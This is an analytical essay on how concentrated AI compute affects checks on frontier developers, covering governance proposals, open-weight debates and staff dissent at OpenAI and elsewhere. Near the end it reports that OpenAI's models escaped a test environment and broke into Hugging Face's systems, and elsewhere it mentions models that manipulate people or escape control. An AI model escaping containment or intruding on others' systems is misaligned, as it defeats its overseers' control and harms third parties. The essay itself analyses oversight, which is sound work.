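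Frontier AI development still has many human witnesses. In July 2026, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) connects their concern with recent automation, including Anthropic's use of Claude Code to produce 80% of its code. The signatures are good evidence that many people still work close to the frontier, but weaker evidence that staff would defy their employers, since Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist also signed.

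Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want companies to keep people involved in AI development even when the work no longer requires them. Separate human teams would control different stages of development, and several people would review all the code. They also suggest training AI systems to alert independent outsiders when someone asks for help with a coup. Such alerts might partly make up for the loss of staff who could have witnessed a plot, but only if the company's leader could not secretly retrain the systems to stop sending them.

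Automation could improve oversight if auditors benefited from it too. A small team with thousands of AI assistants could read far more of a company's records than human inspectors ever have. But the team would need models about as good as the company's and enough chips to run them, so it might depend on the company it was auditing.

### Why restricting AI might leave society less prepared

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to concentration for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they argue that AI will probably spread gradually, as electricity did, and they don't expect an uncontrollable superintelligence. They oppose what they call nonproliferation, policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences for developers or bans on publishing models. They would rather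 make society more resilient to harm from AI.

Nonproliferation works only while the restrictions hold. Someone might leak a model, an adversary might learn to train its own, or a safety technique might fail. A government that had relied on keeping AI scarce would by then have neglected its other defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA or helping hospitals to secure their computers. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about many applications relying on one model, because an attacker who found a flaw in it could exploit them all. They compare this with the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Safety research would suffer too, since only staff at a few companies would have deep access to the best models.

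Concentrated control over compute contributes to customers' reliance on a few frontier models by limiting how many companies can train them. But customers may still choose the same model because it is the best or the cheapest, even if twenty others are available, so spreading chips more widely would only partly solve the problem.

Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay is a reply to the writer Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's unpredictable dangers justify stopping companies from selling some products. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that limits on nuclear weapons work because the weapons are very hard to build without enriched uranium, and claim that AI has no such physical bottleneck. They argue that rivals can match frontier capabilities within months,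 so restrictions delay them only briefly.

That claim conflicts with the case for compute governance, which treats chips as such a bottleneck. Both sides are partly right. A shortage of chips can stop a company from training the first model with a new capability, but it does much less to stop others from distilling that model, which means training a cheaper imitation on its answers. Chip controls can therefore delay the spread of a capability but probably can't prevent it.

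Kapoor and Narayanan find some encouragement in computer security, where software that finds vulnerabilities much faster than any person has been free for years and became mainly a tool for defenders. They admit that earlier transitions were painful, that schools and hospitals remain poorly defended, that restricting access to advanced AI might help in the short run, and that the US government has been slow to invest in resilience. The last point is a serious weakness in their position, because a country that dropped its restrictions and never built the defences would be worse off than one that kept the restrictions.

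They also acknowledge that some of their policies could backfire. Encouraging competition and open models would help with ordinary AI but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise governments to go ahead cautiously and be ready to change course, but that may be impossible with open models because a release can't be undone.

### The case for open models

Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run and modify them. The success of one such model, Kimi K3, led some American officials to consider restrictions. In response, companies signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July that had more than 270 signatories by early August.

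The signatories argue that closed models can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. With open models, many researchers can look for flaws, and customers don't have to depend on one supplier. The signatories concede that developers lose control of a model once they release it, and that modified versions are hard to trace.

Many of those on the list have a commercial interest. Chip designers such as Nvidia and cloud companies such as Amazon earn more when other organisations run their own models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that Google and OpenAI joined although most of their models are closed. The commercial interests don't refute the argument, but they make the length of the list poor evidence for it.

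Open weights spread the use of AI much further than they spread the ability to train it. Users of an open model can keep running it without the developer's permission, which is a real check on the developer. But they still need someone with a very large cluster to train its successor and choose to publish that too. The signatories partly recognise this and ask governments to give start-ups and researchers more access to compute.

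In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, accepts that advanced AI could help people build biological weapons. But he objects to a "permissioned frontier", where scientists can do leading research only if a few companies let them. His example is an Anthropic policy, since reversed, that could silently worsen a model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. He proposes a public research commons with frontier-scale compute, and argues that safety improves when many people can find and correct mistakes. He concedes that the commons would never match the largest companies' budgets. It could check their claims and try neglected ideas, but it probably could not replace them.

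Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, says he is worried that a handful of companies or people could end up controlling AI (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*). He thinks fear of losing control to machines could bring this about by persuading people to give up liberty for safety.

### Racing and access to dangerous capabilities

Having more developers may intensify racing, because each has a reason to cut corners before a competitor does. Making models more widely available may also give more people access to dangerous capabilities. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, emphasises this danger in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* (July 2026). He opposes a ban on open models and thinks those without dangerous capabilities are a public good, but he doubts that wide access always favours defenders. A capable model might help someone quickly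 turn a virus into a weapon with ordinary materials, while producing and distributing a vaccine would take years.

Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He also wants to keep advanced chips out of China, because his greatest fear is an authoritarian government with the most powerful AI. He would therefore keep compute concentrated in some countries to stop such a government from concentrating power.

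Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar respond to the worry about access by proposing a middle course between one holder and everyone. They would share most strategic abilities widely. Hacking tools would go first to people who protect critical systems, and several government bodies would oversee weapons research without publishing it. No single person would have exclusive use of a dangerous capability, and terrorists would not have it. The scheme works only for models that stay under someone's control, so it doesn't answer Amodei's concern about open weights. It also requires the companies with the best models to share them, which they may refuse to do unless the law compels them.

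Hadshar and Davidson respond to the concern about racing by arguing that governments can regulate competing companies and that competition sometimes rewards safety. For example, developers may examine each other's models or publish safety research to look more responsible. This reply is less convincing, since customers often can't tell which model is safer and the regulation may never come. Racing could also make a catastrophe from misaligned AI more likely. Hadshar and Davidson can accept some of that risk because they think such a catastrophe is unlikely, whereas MIRI's researchers think it is likely and would accept much more concentration to avoid it.

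## The case that binding rules matter more than the number of controllers

Some people think the number of controllers matters less than whether anyone can stop a decision. They differ from supporters of compute governance, who prefer few controllers because inspectors can watch them all, and from critics of concentration, who want more controllers so that they can check each other. Ten developers might all press ahead with something dangerous because each fears falling behind. A single project might hold back if someone outside its leadership could refuse permission.

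Some people hold this view because they think governments may centralise AI development even if critics object, so someone should design the checks in advance. Others see advantages in having few developers, because a developer with a temporary monopoly could slow down without being overtaken, and regulators can monitor a few firms more easily than many.

### What counts as being able to say no

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent or interrupt it in time to change the outcome. They must also be accountable if they fail to act. Under this definition, warnings, audits and published reports don't amount to control. A working off switch counts only if someone has the information, independence and time to decide to use it.

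Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a test for any organisation that claims to have its AI under control. The organisation must name the person who owns the decision, not a committee or a job title. It must give the date the arrangement took effect and a number that someone else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. It must also point to a stop that someone has used, or has tested in front of independent observers. An organisation that has neither used nor tested a stop can still pass by admitting it. The test does not score organisations by their number of stops, because frequent stops may mean that the supervisor is alert or that the work is careless.

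A company could answer these questions without slowing down or revealing technical secrets, so one company could go first. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have a stake in the idea. They collect fifty older mechanisms, such as football referees and stock-exchange circuit breakers, but present them as illustrations, not as evidence that the same arrangements would work for AI.

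### A national project with checks inside it

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) imagines that the US government has taken direct control of AGI development, and takes no position on whether it should. One way to gain that control is through compute. The Defense Production Act lets a president direct the distribution of materials essential to national defence. If the government took all the chips needed for frontier training, it would in effect ban such training elsewhere without nationalising any company. Experts disagree about whether a president could do this without Congress or the courts.

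Her main check is a civilian board of technical experts. An act of Congress would give the board power to approve or refuse training at each new compute threshold, and to decide how the project could use new models internally. The technical team would have to present a safety case before starting the main training run, refining the model later, using it internally or giving it access to more systems. Work would continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed. The physicists who advised the Manhattan Project's Interim Committee on the use of the atomic bomb could only make non-binding recommendations.

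Anyone on a technical team who suspected an imminent danger could also halt a training run through one designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. The person who called the halt might have an hour to justify it to the project's auditors. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, and the board would decide when to resume.

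Hastings-Woodhouse argues that a single project could keep to its limits more easily than competing companies can. When she wrote, Anthropic's safety policy let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. A project with no domestic rivals would need such an exception less, though competition from China might still be a reason to have one.

The design offers little protection against the government that runs the project. The board would rule only on technical safety, partly so that it did not become too powerful. It could refuse a model that might escape human control, but not one that the president planned to use against political opponents. Hastings-Woodhouse leaves the concentration of power outside her scope, although she thinks the project should plan for emergencies that include an internal coup. If Congress copied the nuclear safety bodies she suggests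 as models, the president would also choose the board's members, subject to the Senate's approval.

The project would not yet pass Rosenbacke and colleagues' test. The board votes as a body and the colleague who carries out a halt holds a rotating post, so no named person is responsible for a decision to proceed. Congress could fix that by requiring each board member to sign their vote and give reasons. The date would be the day the act came into force.

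Trustworthy numbers would be harder to get. A risk team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint, but its members would work for the project, and there is no settled method for making such estimates. Outsiders could more easily verify a count of the plans that changed after someone objected. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests creating an inspector general for the project, who could publish that count.

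At first, the project could truthfully say that nobody had used its mechanism for stopping training. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes drills for sending emergency warnings, but testing the stop mechanism would require halting a real training run while independent observers watched. Even a project that met all four criteria might have nobody who could refuse the president.

### A project shared between governments

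Forethought published Hadshar and Davidson's case against merging Western AI projects, but it has also published *An international project to develop AGI*. This plan takes as its model Intelsat, the organisation that the United States and its partners set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The project would have at least a short monopoly on developing AGI, so that it could pause for a few months at a dangerous point. Members would promise not to train models with more than 10²⁷ FLOP without the project's permission. If training compute kept growing at its earlier rate, frontier developers had passed that limit by mid-2026.

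The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, and four countries essential to the chip supply chain (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Taiwan would not be a founder, but both it and China could invest later. Countries that stayed out would still receive some of the profits, provided they did not attack members or train very large models of their own.

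The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to settle ordinary questions alone. The other eight founders would share 15%. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders, so any four founders could block them. But enforcing the agreement would also be a major decision, and nobody could reach two-thirds of the votes without the United States. The other members could therefore prevent the United States from deploying a model but could not vote to punish it for breaking the rules.

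The draft treaty has another gap. Companies could buy equity in the project, but their equity would carry no votes. If they bought the whole 23% that Forethought sets aside for later investors, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5% of the votes, enough to pass the two-thirds mark alone. Only the requirement that six founders consent would then restrain it, and Forethought includes that requirement in its summary of the plan but not in the treaty text.

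The project would have safeguards besides voting. Half of its chips would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and each country would hold only one part of the encrypted model. The leaders of every founding country would also have access to kill switches for the data centres, so a government that lost a vote could still turn off the chips. This is the most direct use of compute as a check in any of the four designs, but any of the nine governments could also threaten to use the switch to win concessions on other issues.

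Forethought suspects that the United States would refuse shared kill switches. Its fallback is for each founder to own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those, so the American share would keep running whatever the others did. The whole plan is tentative, and Forethought worries about bureaucracy and about whether the project would concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would. It has become more hesitant since the first draft, partly because it now thinks ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to solve alignment.

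In 2023 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, proposed a network of public-interest laboratories. If one failed or a government captured it, the others could carry on. But the laboratories would have to divide the available chips and find some way to avoid racing each other.

### Private certifiers with a government licence

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would have private organizations both develop AI and do most of the supervision. A government commission would license several private bodies to set safety and security standards. Developers could choose to join one, which would audit them every year. In return, a certified developer would be protected from lawsuits by people harmed by a customer's misuse of its model, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

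A certifier could withdraw this protection from a developer that broke its standards. The commission could also revoke a negligent certifier's licence, and all of that certifier's clients would then lose their protection. Ball intends this to stop companies from all choosing the most lenient certifier, since each could lose its protection through the others' carelessness.

The rules would apply to whole companies rather than to models above a compute threshold. Ball points out that developers now change their models almost weekly, and that many thresholds would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from extra training at a later stage. He also opposes chips that monitor their own use, because they would put a security weakness into all advanced hardware. Chinese hackers, for example, entered American telephone networks at least partly through access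 that the law required for police wiretaps.

Nobody in this design can halt a training run. The heaviest penalty is the loss of a legal privilege, and a developer that expected its next model to be worth far more than any lawsuit would cost could leave the scheme or never join. The privilege also covers only misuse by customers, so losing it would matter little to a company that kept its strongest model for itself.

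Concentration makes the penalty less credible. If one certifier had three of the five leading American developers as clients, revoking its licence would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once, and the commission might be unwilling to do it. With twenty developers and six certifiers, revoking a licence would be easier. Compute contributes to this problem only to the extent that its cost keeps the number of developers low.

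### Supervising AI companies like large banks

Bank supervisors have more power than Ball's certifiers. They work inside the bank, but their pay comes from the state or an industry levy. They can start with a question, then issue a warning or an order, and finally withdraw the bank's licence. Banks know what comes next, so most disputes end early. Rosenbacke and colleagues want similar supervisors at AI companies, with the power to stop training above a stated compute threshold, the release of very capable models and the use of autonomous agents outside a test environment. The embedded evaluators that some companies have promised would have similar access but no power to stop anything.

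Rosenbacke and colleagues think lasting supervision will need a law, but they would begin with a contract between the companies and an independent body. The New York clearing house had a similar arrangement before the United States had a central bank. It examined its member banks and could suspend or expel those that did not pass. But a contract binds only those who sign it, and an AI company facing a very costly stop could withdraw, restructure or move its work abroad.

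They suggest that, in the meantime, investors, insurers, customers and cloud providers refuse to deal with unsupervised companies. Concentrated compute would help, because a few cloud providers could require supervision of the companies that rent from them, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. That requirement would not affect Google, which owns its chips.

Greg Jensen, managing chief investment officer of the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, proposed rules for the largest holders of compute in an interview with The Information, which Bridgewater's profile page *Greg Jensen* lists under 17 September 2026. According to 杨's Chinese summary of the interview, *算力已成不可或缺的基础资源，桥水：应对AI算力巨头进行监管*, he would put any company with more than about 5% of American or world compute under rules like those for systemically important banks, whose failure could bring down the financial system. He would also apply standards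 to every AI model that enters the American market. HedgeCo's *Bridgewater Pitched Policymakers on an AI "Token Tax"* (2026) adds that Bridgewater wants regulators to interview AI companies' staff regularly about safety risks.

Which companies the 5% rule would cover depends on whether it counts chips owned or chips used. At the end of 2025, 5% of all AI chips sold worldwide was about 1 million H100-equivalents, and Google owned five times that. A rule based on ownership would cover the companies that rent chips to OpenAI and Anthropic, but not the two developers themselves. A rule based on use would cover both, because OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operating compute and Anthropic about 7% to 10%. SpaceXAI used 4% to 5% of the world total but probably more than 5% of the American total. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's compute, so any one of them is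 unlikely to reach the threshold.

Jensen is also open to a limit on how much compute one company may hold, which he compares to limits on traders' positions in financial markets. That would change the number of controllers as well as the rules they follow. A 5% limit, for example, would make Google give up about four-fifths of its chips and spread the world's stock among at least twenty holders. Bridgewater says the rules and taxes it recommends would apply to it too, but its AI investments could also gain if the public accepted the technology more readily.

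Bank supervision can fail even when the supervisor has strong powers. The Swiss regulator FINMA worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but it never used the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. FINMA might well have passed the test in *Who Can Say No?*, because it could have pointed to orders it had issued. The test shows whether a supervisor can stop a company, but not whether it will do so when closing the company would be very costly. Because a few companies hold so much compute, an AI supervisor would often be in that position.

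### Whether those in power can undo the rules

Hadshar and Davidson object that a single Western project might ignore the policies meant to restrain it. Their objection applies to some extent to all four designs, because a policy is easier to remove than a company's rivals. President Biden's executive order on large training runs lasted about fifteen months before his successor revoked it, which took only a signature.

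The objection is most serious for a national project. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) notes that a government can watch a private AI company and take it over if it becomes too powerful, because the government starts with far more force. A government-run project has nobody above it at home. Other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment, but those are dangerous ways to enforce a rule. Forethought sees a reason for a government to run the first AGI project if it might grow into a world government, because companies' rules were never meant to restrain political power. Forethought also expects the government to take over a private project eventually, but doesn't claim a government project would be better overall.

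One reply is that rivals are not permanent either, since they can merge, run out of money or fall too far behind to matter. They also do not prevent a decision they all want to take, such as training a larger model before anyone understands the last one. Competition can even weaken the rules, as Anthropic's exception for less cautious rivals shows.

The better reply is that some rules are much harder to reverse than others. One president can revoke an executive order, but repealing a statute takes Congress. A treaty with shared kill switches would let several governments stop the project even after one of them had broken its promises. Forethought similarly argues for involving several governments so that if one becomes authoritarian, the others can oppose it. Under Forethought's own plan, though, the others could not outvote the United States, so they would need the kill switches to oppose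 it.

This reply is partly a concession to the objection, because it relies on several independent centres of power, which would hold vetoes instead of running competing AI projects. A veto can halt a project, which a competitor usually can't do. But competitors have their own models and engineers, so they are better placed to notice that something is wrong. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that a supervisor would depend on the company for access and for much of the expertise needed to understand what it saw. A foreign government with a kill switch would have the same difficulty, and it might learn of a danger too late or shut down a project that was safe.

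Vetoes and rivals can't constrain a project that gets far enough ahead. Forethought thinks that after a very rapid advance in AI, the first project to reach superintelligence might be able to disarm other states and stop them from building superintelligence themselves. Any government that wanted a working kill switch would need to install and test it before then.

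## Whether staff can change decisions by leaving or acting together

Staff already hold a kind of veto, because a developer can't train a frontier model if enough of its researchers refuse. They also understand what they would be stopping, unlike a foreign government with a kill switch. Whether they use that power depends on what they would lose, which depends partly on who else has a large computing cluster.

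### Leaving and speaking up

Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) introduced the terms exit (leaving) and voice (objecting) and explains how the two affect each other. Managers take a complaint more seriously from someone who could leave, but people who can leave easily have less reason to stay and complain. Loyalty, or attachment to the organisation, makes people slower to leave, which gives them more time to object.

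Hirschman also noticed that a little competition can benefit a badly run organisation. If the people who care most about quality leave first, the organisation loses its loudest critics. A developer whose safety researchers all moved to a single, more cautious rival might find it easier to carry on as before.

A researcher who leaves a frontier developer loses access to its computing cluster. Someone who studies how very large models behave during training can't continue that work on a university's few hundred chips, and only a handful of other employers have enough. If they have no comparable job to go to, their threat to leave is hard to believe. Someone who writes policy needs almost no compute, so the concentration of chips barely affects their decision to stay or leave.

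### When speaking up is worth the risk

Suppose a researcher thinks her employer is about to make a dangerous decision. Let p be the chance that her objection changes the decision, and B the value she places on changing it. Let r be the chance that her employer punishes her, and L what she would lose if punished. Speaking up is worth the risk if pB is greater than rL.

Suppose B is 100, p is 0.1 and r is 0.2. The expected benefit of speaking is then 10. If L is 40, the expected loss is 8, so she speaks, but if L is 60, the expected loss is 12 and she keeps quiet. She breaks even when L is 50.

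Concentrated compute can raise L past that point. Suppose she would lose 20 from being dismissed if another developer with a comparable cluster hired her, and 100 if none did, and that each such developer independently has a 30% chance of hiring her.

| Other developers with a comparable cluster | Chance of at least one offer | L | Expected loss (rL) | Does she speak? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 76% | 39 | 7.8 | Yes |
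| 3 | 66% | 47 | 9.5 | Yes |
| 2 | 51% | 59 | 11.8 | No |
| 1 | 30% | 76 | 15.2 | No |
| 0 | 0% | 100 | 20.0 | No |

In this example, a fall from five developers to three is enough to silence her. Real employers don't decide independently. If they all avoid people known for criticising their employers, having four of them helps her much less than it does in the table. L also includes losses unrelated to chips, such as unvested shares or, for some foreign staff, a visa.

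Concentrated compute raises L, but a shortage of talent can raise p. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that competition for the best researchers has pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI companies' chief executives must put safety first and accept regulation if they want to keep these researchers. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, also argues that companies give way to critics partly because they fear losing staff.

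If the researcher in the example were so hard to replace that p rose to 0.3, the expected benefit would be 30. She would then speak even if she had no other developer to go to. Few employees are that hard to replace, and those who are may have a lot of money to lose.

### How one hesitant colleague can stop a protest

Acting together raises p and lowers r. Suppose each colleague who has already objected adds 0.05 to p and subtracts 0.02 from r. With L at 60, the researcher would stay silent if she were alone, but she objects if one colleague already has, because her expected benefit rises to 15 and her expected loss falls to 10.8. With five colleagues, the expected benefit is 35 and the expected loss is 6.

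These sums assume that she values having helped change the decision. If she cared only about the result, she would count only the 0.05 that her objection adds to p, which is worth 5. She would then let others take the risk until six of them had objected.

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978), a sociology paper, explains riots, strikes and similar events in terms of each person's threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will join. Granovetter expected untenured teachers to have higher thresholds for striking than tenured ones, because untenured teachers have more to fear from being among the first.

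In a hypothetical group of ten employees whose thresholds run from 0 to 9, the person with threshold 0 objects without waiting for anyone. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, and those two are enough for the person with threshold 2. The protest grows this way until all ten have joined.

Now suppose the second person's threshold rises from 1 to 2. The first person objects, but everyone else is waiting for at least two people, so the protest ends there. The average threshold rises only from 4.5 to 4.6, but the number of protesters falls from ten to one.

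Concentration could cause that change. In the table, L is about 60 when two other developers might hire the researcher and 100 when there are no other developers. If each colleague affects p and r as above, an L of 60 gives a threshold of 1 and an L of 100 gives a threshold of 2. A merger of all the developers would probably raise several people's thresholds at once.

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives the exact condition for everyone to join. For every n from 0 to one less than the group's size, more than n people must have a threshold of n or less. In the second group of ten, only one person has a threshold of 1 or less, so the condition fails when n is 1.

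Macy and Evtushenko then added some randomness to the model, so that people sometimes join a little before their threshold is reached or fail to join after it has passed. In the stalled group, two people are waiting for a second objector. At the lower of the two levels of randomness mainly used, each would have about a 12% chance per round of joining anyway, and either could restart the protest. They found that a little randomness makes the outcome depend less on one person's threshold, especially in large groups. In a company with thousands of staff, one person's threshold therefore probably matters less than the ten-person example suggests.

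The economist Timur Kuran argued that the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised even the people who took part because citizens had hidden their dislike of their governments, so nobody knew how many others would join a protest. Staff who keep quiet about their objections can mislead each other in the same way, and their employer may also overestimate its support.

An open letter can correct this by showing people who agrees with them. In early 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed one about the US government's pressure on AI companies over military uses. They argued that the government's strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*).

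### OpenAI in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. According to TBPN Digest (2025), which summarises Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist*, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever had sent another board member documents accusing Altman of lying. Board members also discovered that Altman had misrepresented safety approvals for changes to GPT-4. The dismissal was therefore at least partly an attempt at oversight.

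*OpenAI uprising offers a critical lesson on maintaining employee confidence in leadership* (Abrams and Williams, 2023) describes how hundreds of employees sided with Altman over the weekend. By early Monday they were threatening to quit unless the board resigned, according to The Information's *OpenAI's PR Challenge*. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed the letter making this threat, including Sutskever himself. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

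The threat was credible because Microsoft had announced that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would lead a new research group there and, according to the employees' letter, had assured them of jobs for all OpenAI staff. Microsoft was also OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider at the time, so the staff would have moved to the company that owned the clusters they were already using. The board therefore risked losing almost the whole company through a move that would have left the staff little worse off.

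Staff also had a financial reason to want Altman back. According to TBPN Digest, nearly 800 employees stood to profit from a share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The sale might well have collapsed if the dispute had continued.

The case shows the power of both staff and a compute supplier. If nobody had offered the staff a cluster, they could still have resigned, and the board would have struggled to run OpenAI without them. But they would have had to split up among several employers or wait for a start-up to find chips, and more of them might have hesitated. Microsoft's offer removed most of these obstacles. If Microsoft had backed the board instead, the same concentration of compute would have worked against the staff.

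The number of signatures is weaker evidence of the staff's convictions than it seems. The first people to sign took a risk, but once several hundred colleagues had signed, refusing may have been harder than signing. Granovetter warns against inferring what individuals want from what a crowd does. Experts warned that OpenAI might still lose many of its best people even after Altman's return (Hetzner, 2023, *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco*).

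The staff's dissent defeated OpenAI's board, the only body with the formal power to remove the chief executive. Staff can use this kind of power to protect a reckless leader as well as to stop one.

### The Superalignment team's compute

In July 2023, OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the compute it had already secured to controlling AI much more capable than people. It gave the work to a new Superalignment team led by Sutskever and Jan Leike. Both resigned in May 2024. Leike said that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", as Fortune (2024) reported, and that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough compute. OpenAI then disbanded the team.

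The journalist Jeremy Kahn reported that month that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips, and that the team's share never came close to 20%. His sources were about half a dozen unnamed people who knew how the team worked, so the exact share is uncertain. Leike's public complaint supports their general account.

The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the compute that OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. By OpenAI's figures, its computing capacity, measured in electrical power, grew from about 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. If "secured" meant capacity already in use, 20% of the 2023 amount was only about 2% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The share of compute needed to keep the promise would have shrunk every year, but it would still have been substantial when the team was asking for chips.

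OpenAI's managers had the power in this case because they allocated the company's compute. Sutskever and Leike were among the most senior and sought-after researchers in the field, but neither their objections nor their resignations got their team its chips, and no outside supplier took their side.

Leike and Sutskever could still continue their work elsewhere. Leike joined Anthropic, and Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which later rented TPUs from Google. This would have been much harder if OpenAI had been the only company with a large cluster. Spreading the chips among more companies might therefore have made leaving easier still, but it wouldn't have made OpenAI keep its promise. OpenAI lost two of the people most likely to object to how it allocated compute, much as Hirschman's account would predict. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who criticised the company, left in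 the same month.

### Pacing the Frontier

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had 1,134 signatories when it appeared on 28 July, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The signatories said that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. They wanted governments to have tools for slowing AI development across the whole frontier, but didn't ask any company to slow down yet.

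The open letter's cautious wording helped attract signatures. The blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that people could support preparing for a slowdown without thinking one was already necessary. Some signatories had serious doubts. Danny Sawyer, a Google employee quoted in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but he signed because he would prefer a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

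Signing was also unusually safe, because senior leaders at several of the companies had signed too. OpenAI and Anthropic responded warmly, while Meta declined to comment (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*).

Winning over one employer would not have been enough, because a company that slowed down alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The threshold model also applies to companies. If each of five developers would slow down only once another had, all five would have a threshold of 1 and none would start. Macy and Evtushenko use the same example to show how a group can fail to act even though every member wants to.

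A government could break that deadlock by binding all five companies at once, and the letter asks it to prepare for roughly that. The deadlock could also break if each company learned what the others would do. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed partly because the letter creates "common knowledge" of the possible need for coordination. He also wanted developers to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

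Concentration makes it easier for staff to change decisions by acting together, because they have only a few companies to persuade. Compute contributes indirectly, since the cost of frontier training is one reason there are so few. If there were fifty frontier developers, a letter would need support at many more of them, and a few refusals might discourage the rest. No compute supplier had any visible part in the letter's success, so it is better evidence of staff influence than of control over chips.

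The pressure grew in September. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the idea of racing ahead at any cost "absurd" given the stakes. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly attacked its safety practices, and several current colleagues endorsed his concerns. The simple account of exit misses that a public resignation can influence people through the attention it attracts, as Coxon's did, even if the person who leaves never uses a large cluster again.

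Cyprus Mail's *Ten days that changed the course of AI* (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI then called for slower development, and that some made their own commitments. The letter had also asked the US government for help, but President Trump dismissed the alarm about AI as a "hoax".

It's hard to know how much the staff influenced the executives' change of position. A week before the letter appeared, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident alarmed both executives and employees. Curi adds that executives were responding to a political backlash and had come to see some regulation as inevitable. The staff's letter probably still made it easier for chief executives to speak.

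### Political spending at OpenAI

A dispute over political donations is a clearer test, because staff openly disagreed with Brockman, OpenAI's president. He was a major backer of Leading the Future, a political network that had announced more than $100 million in support. By July 2026, seven OpenAI employees had given over $215,000 to a rival group that backs candidates who favour tighter safety rules, according to *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026).

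Brockman later dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI group that some researchers had criticised. The employees' donations came to less than 1% of that sum, so they can't have worried him much as political spending. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) attributes his decision to pressure from staff, drawing on messages from the company's internal Slack.

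OpenAI employees also told Curi they had helped persuade the company to work with state lawmakers instead of resisting regulation. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill on independent audits in California. OpenAI agrees its staff debate these questions, but says what it sees in its own technology ultimately determines its policies. A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" the company, which suggests that people outside OpenAI had noticed their influence too.

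This is the best evidence that staff can change decisions without a compute supplier's help. Their influence probably came from being hard to replace, but it had limits, since OpenAI dismissed three employees the same week Brockman's change of plan became public. OpenAI also lost no chips or time by dropping a donation, so staff who wanted to stop a training run would be asking for much more.

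## Whether individual staff can object: contracts, dismissals and the law

An employee who objects alone lacks the protection that hundreds of signatures give, and her employer can deter her from speaking in several ways, most of which have little to do with chips.

### How a company can keep one employee quiet

AI companies pay staff partly in equity, which usually vests, or becomes the employee's own, over several years. A contract can make even vested equity depend on what the employee signs when she leaves. Any start-up could include such a term, but concentration may raise the sum at stake, because investors will pay more for a stake in one of five frontier developers than in one of fifty. A booming market also raises it.

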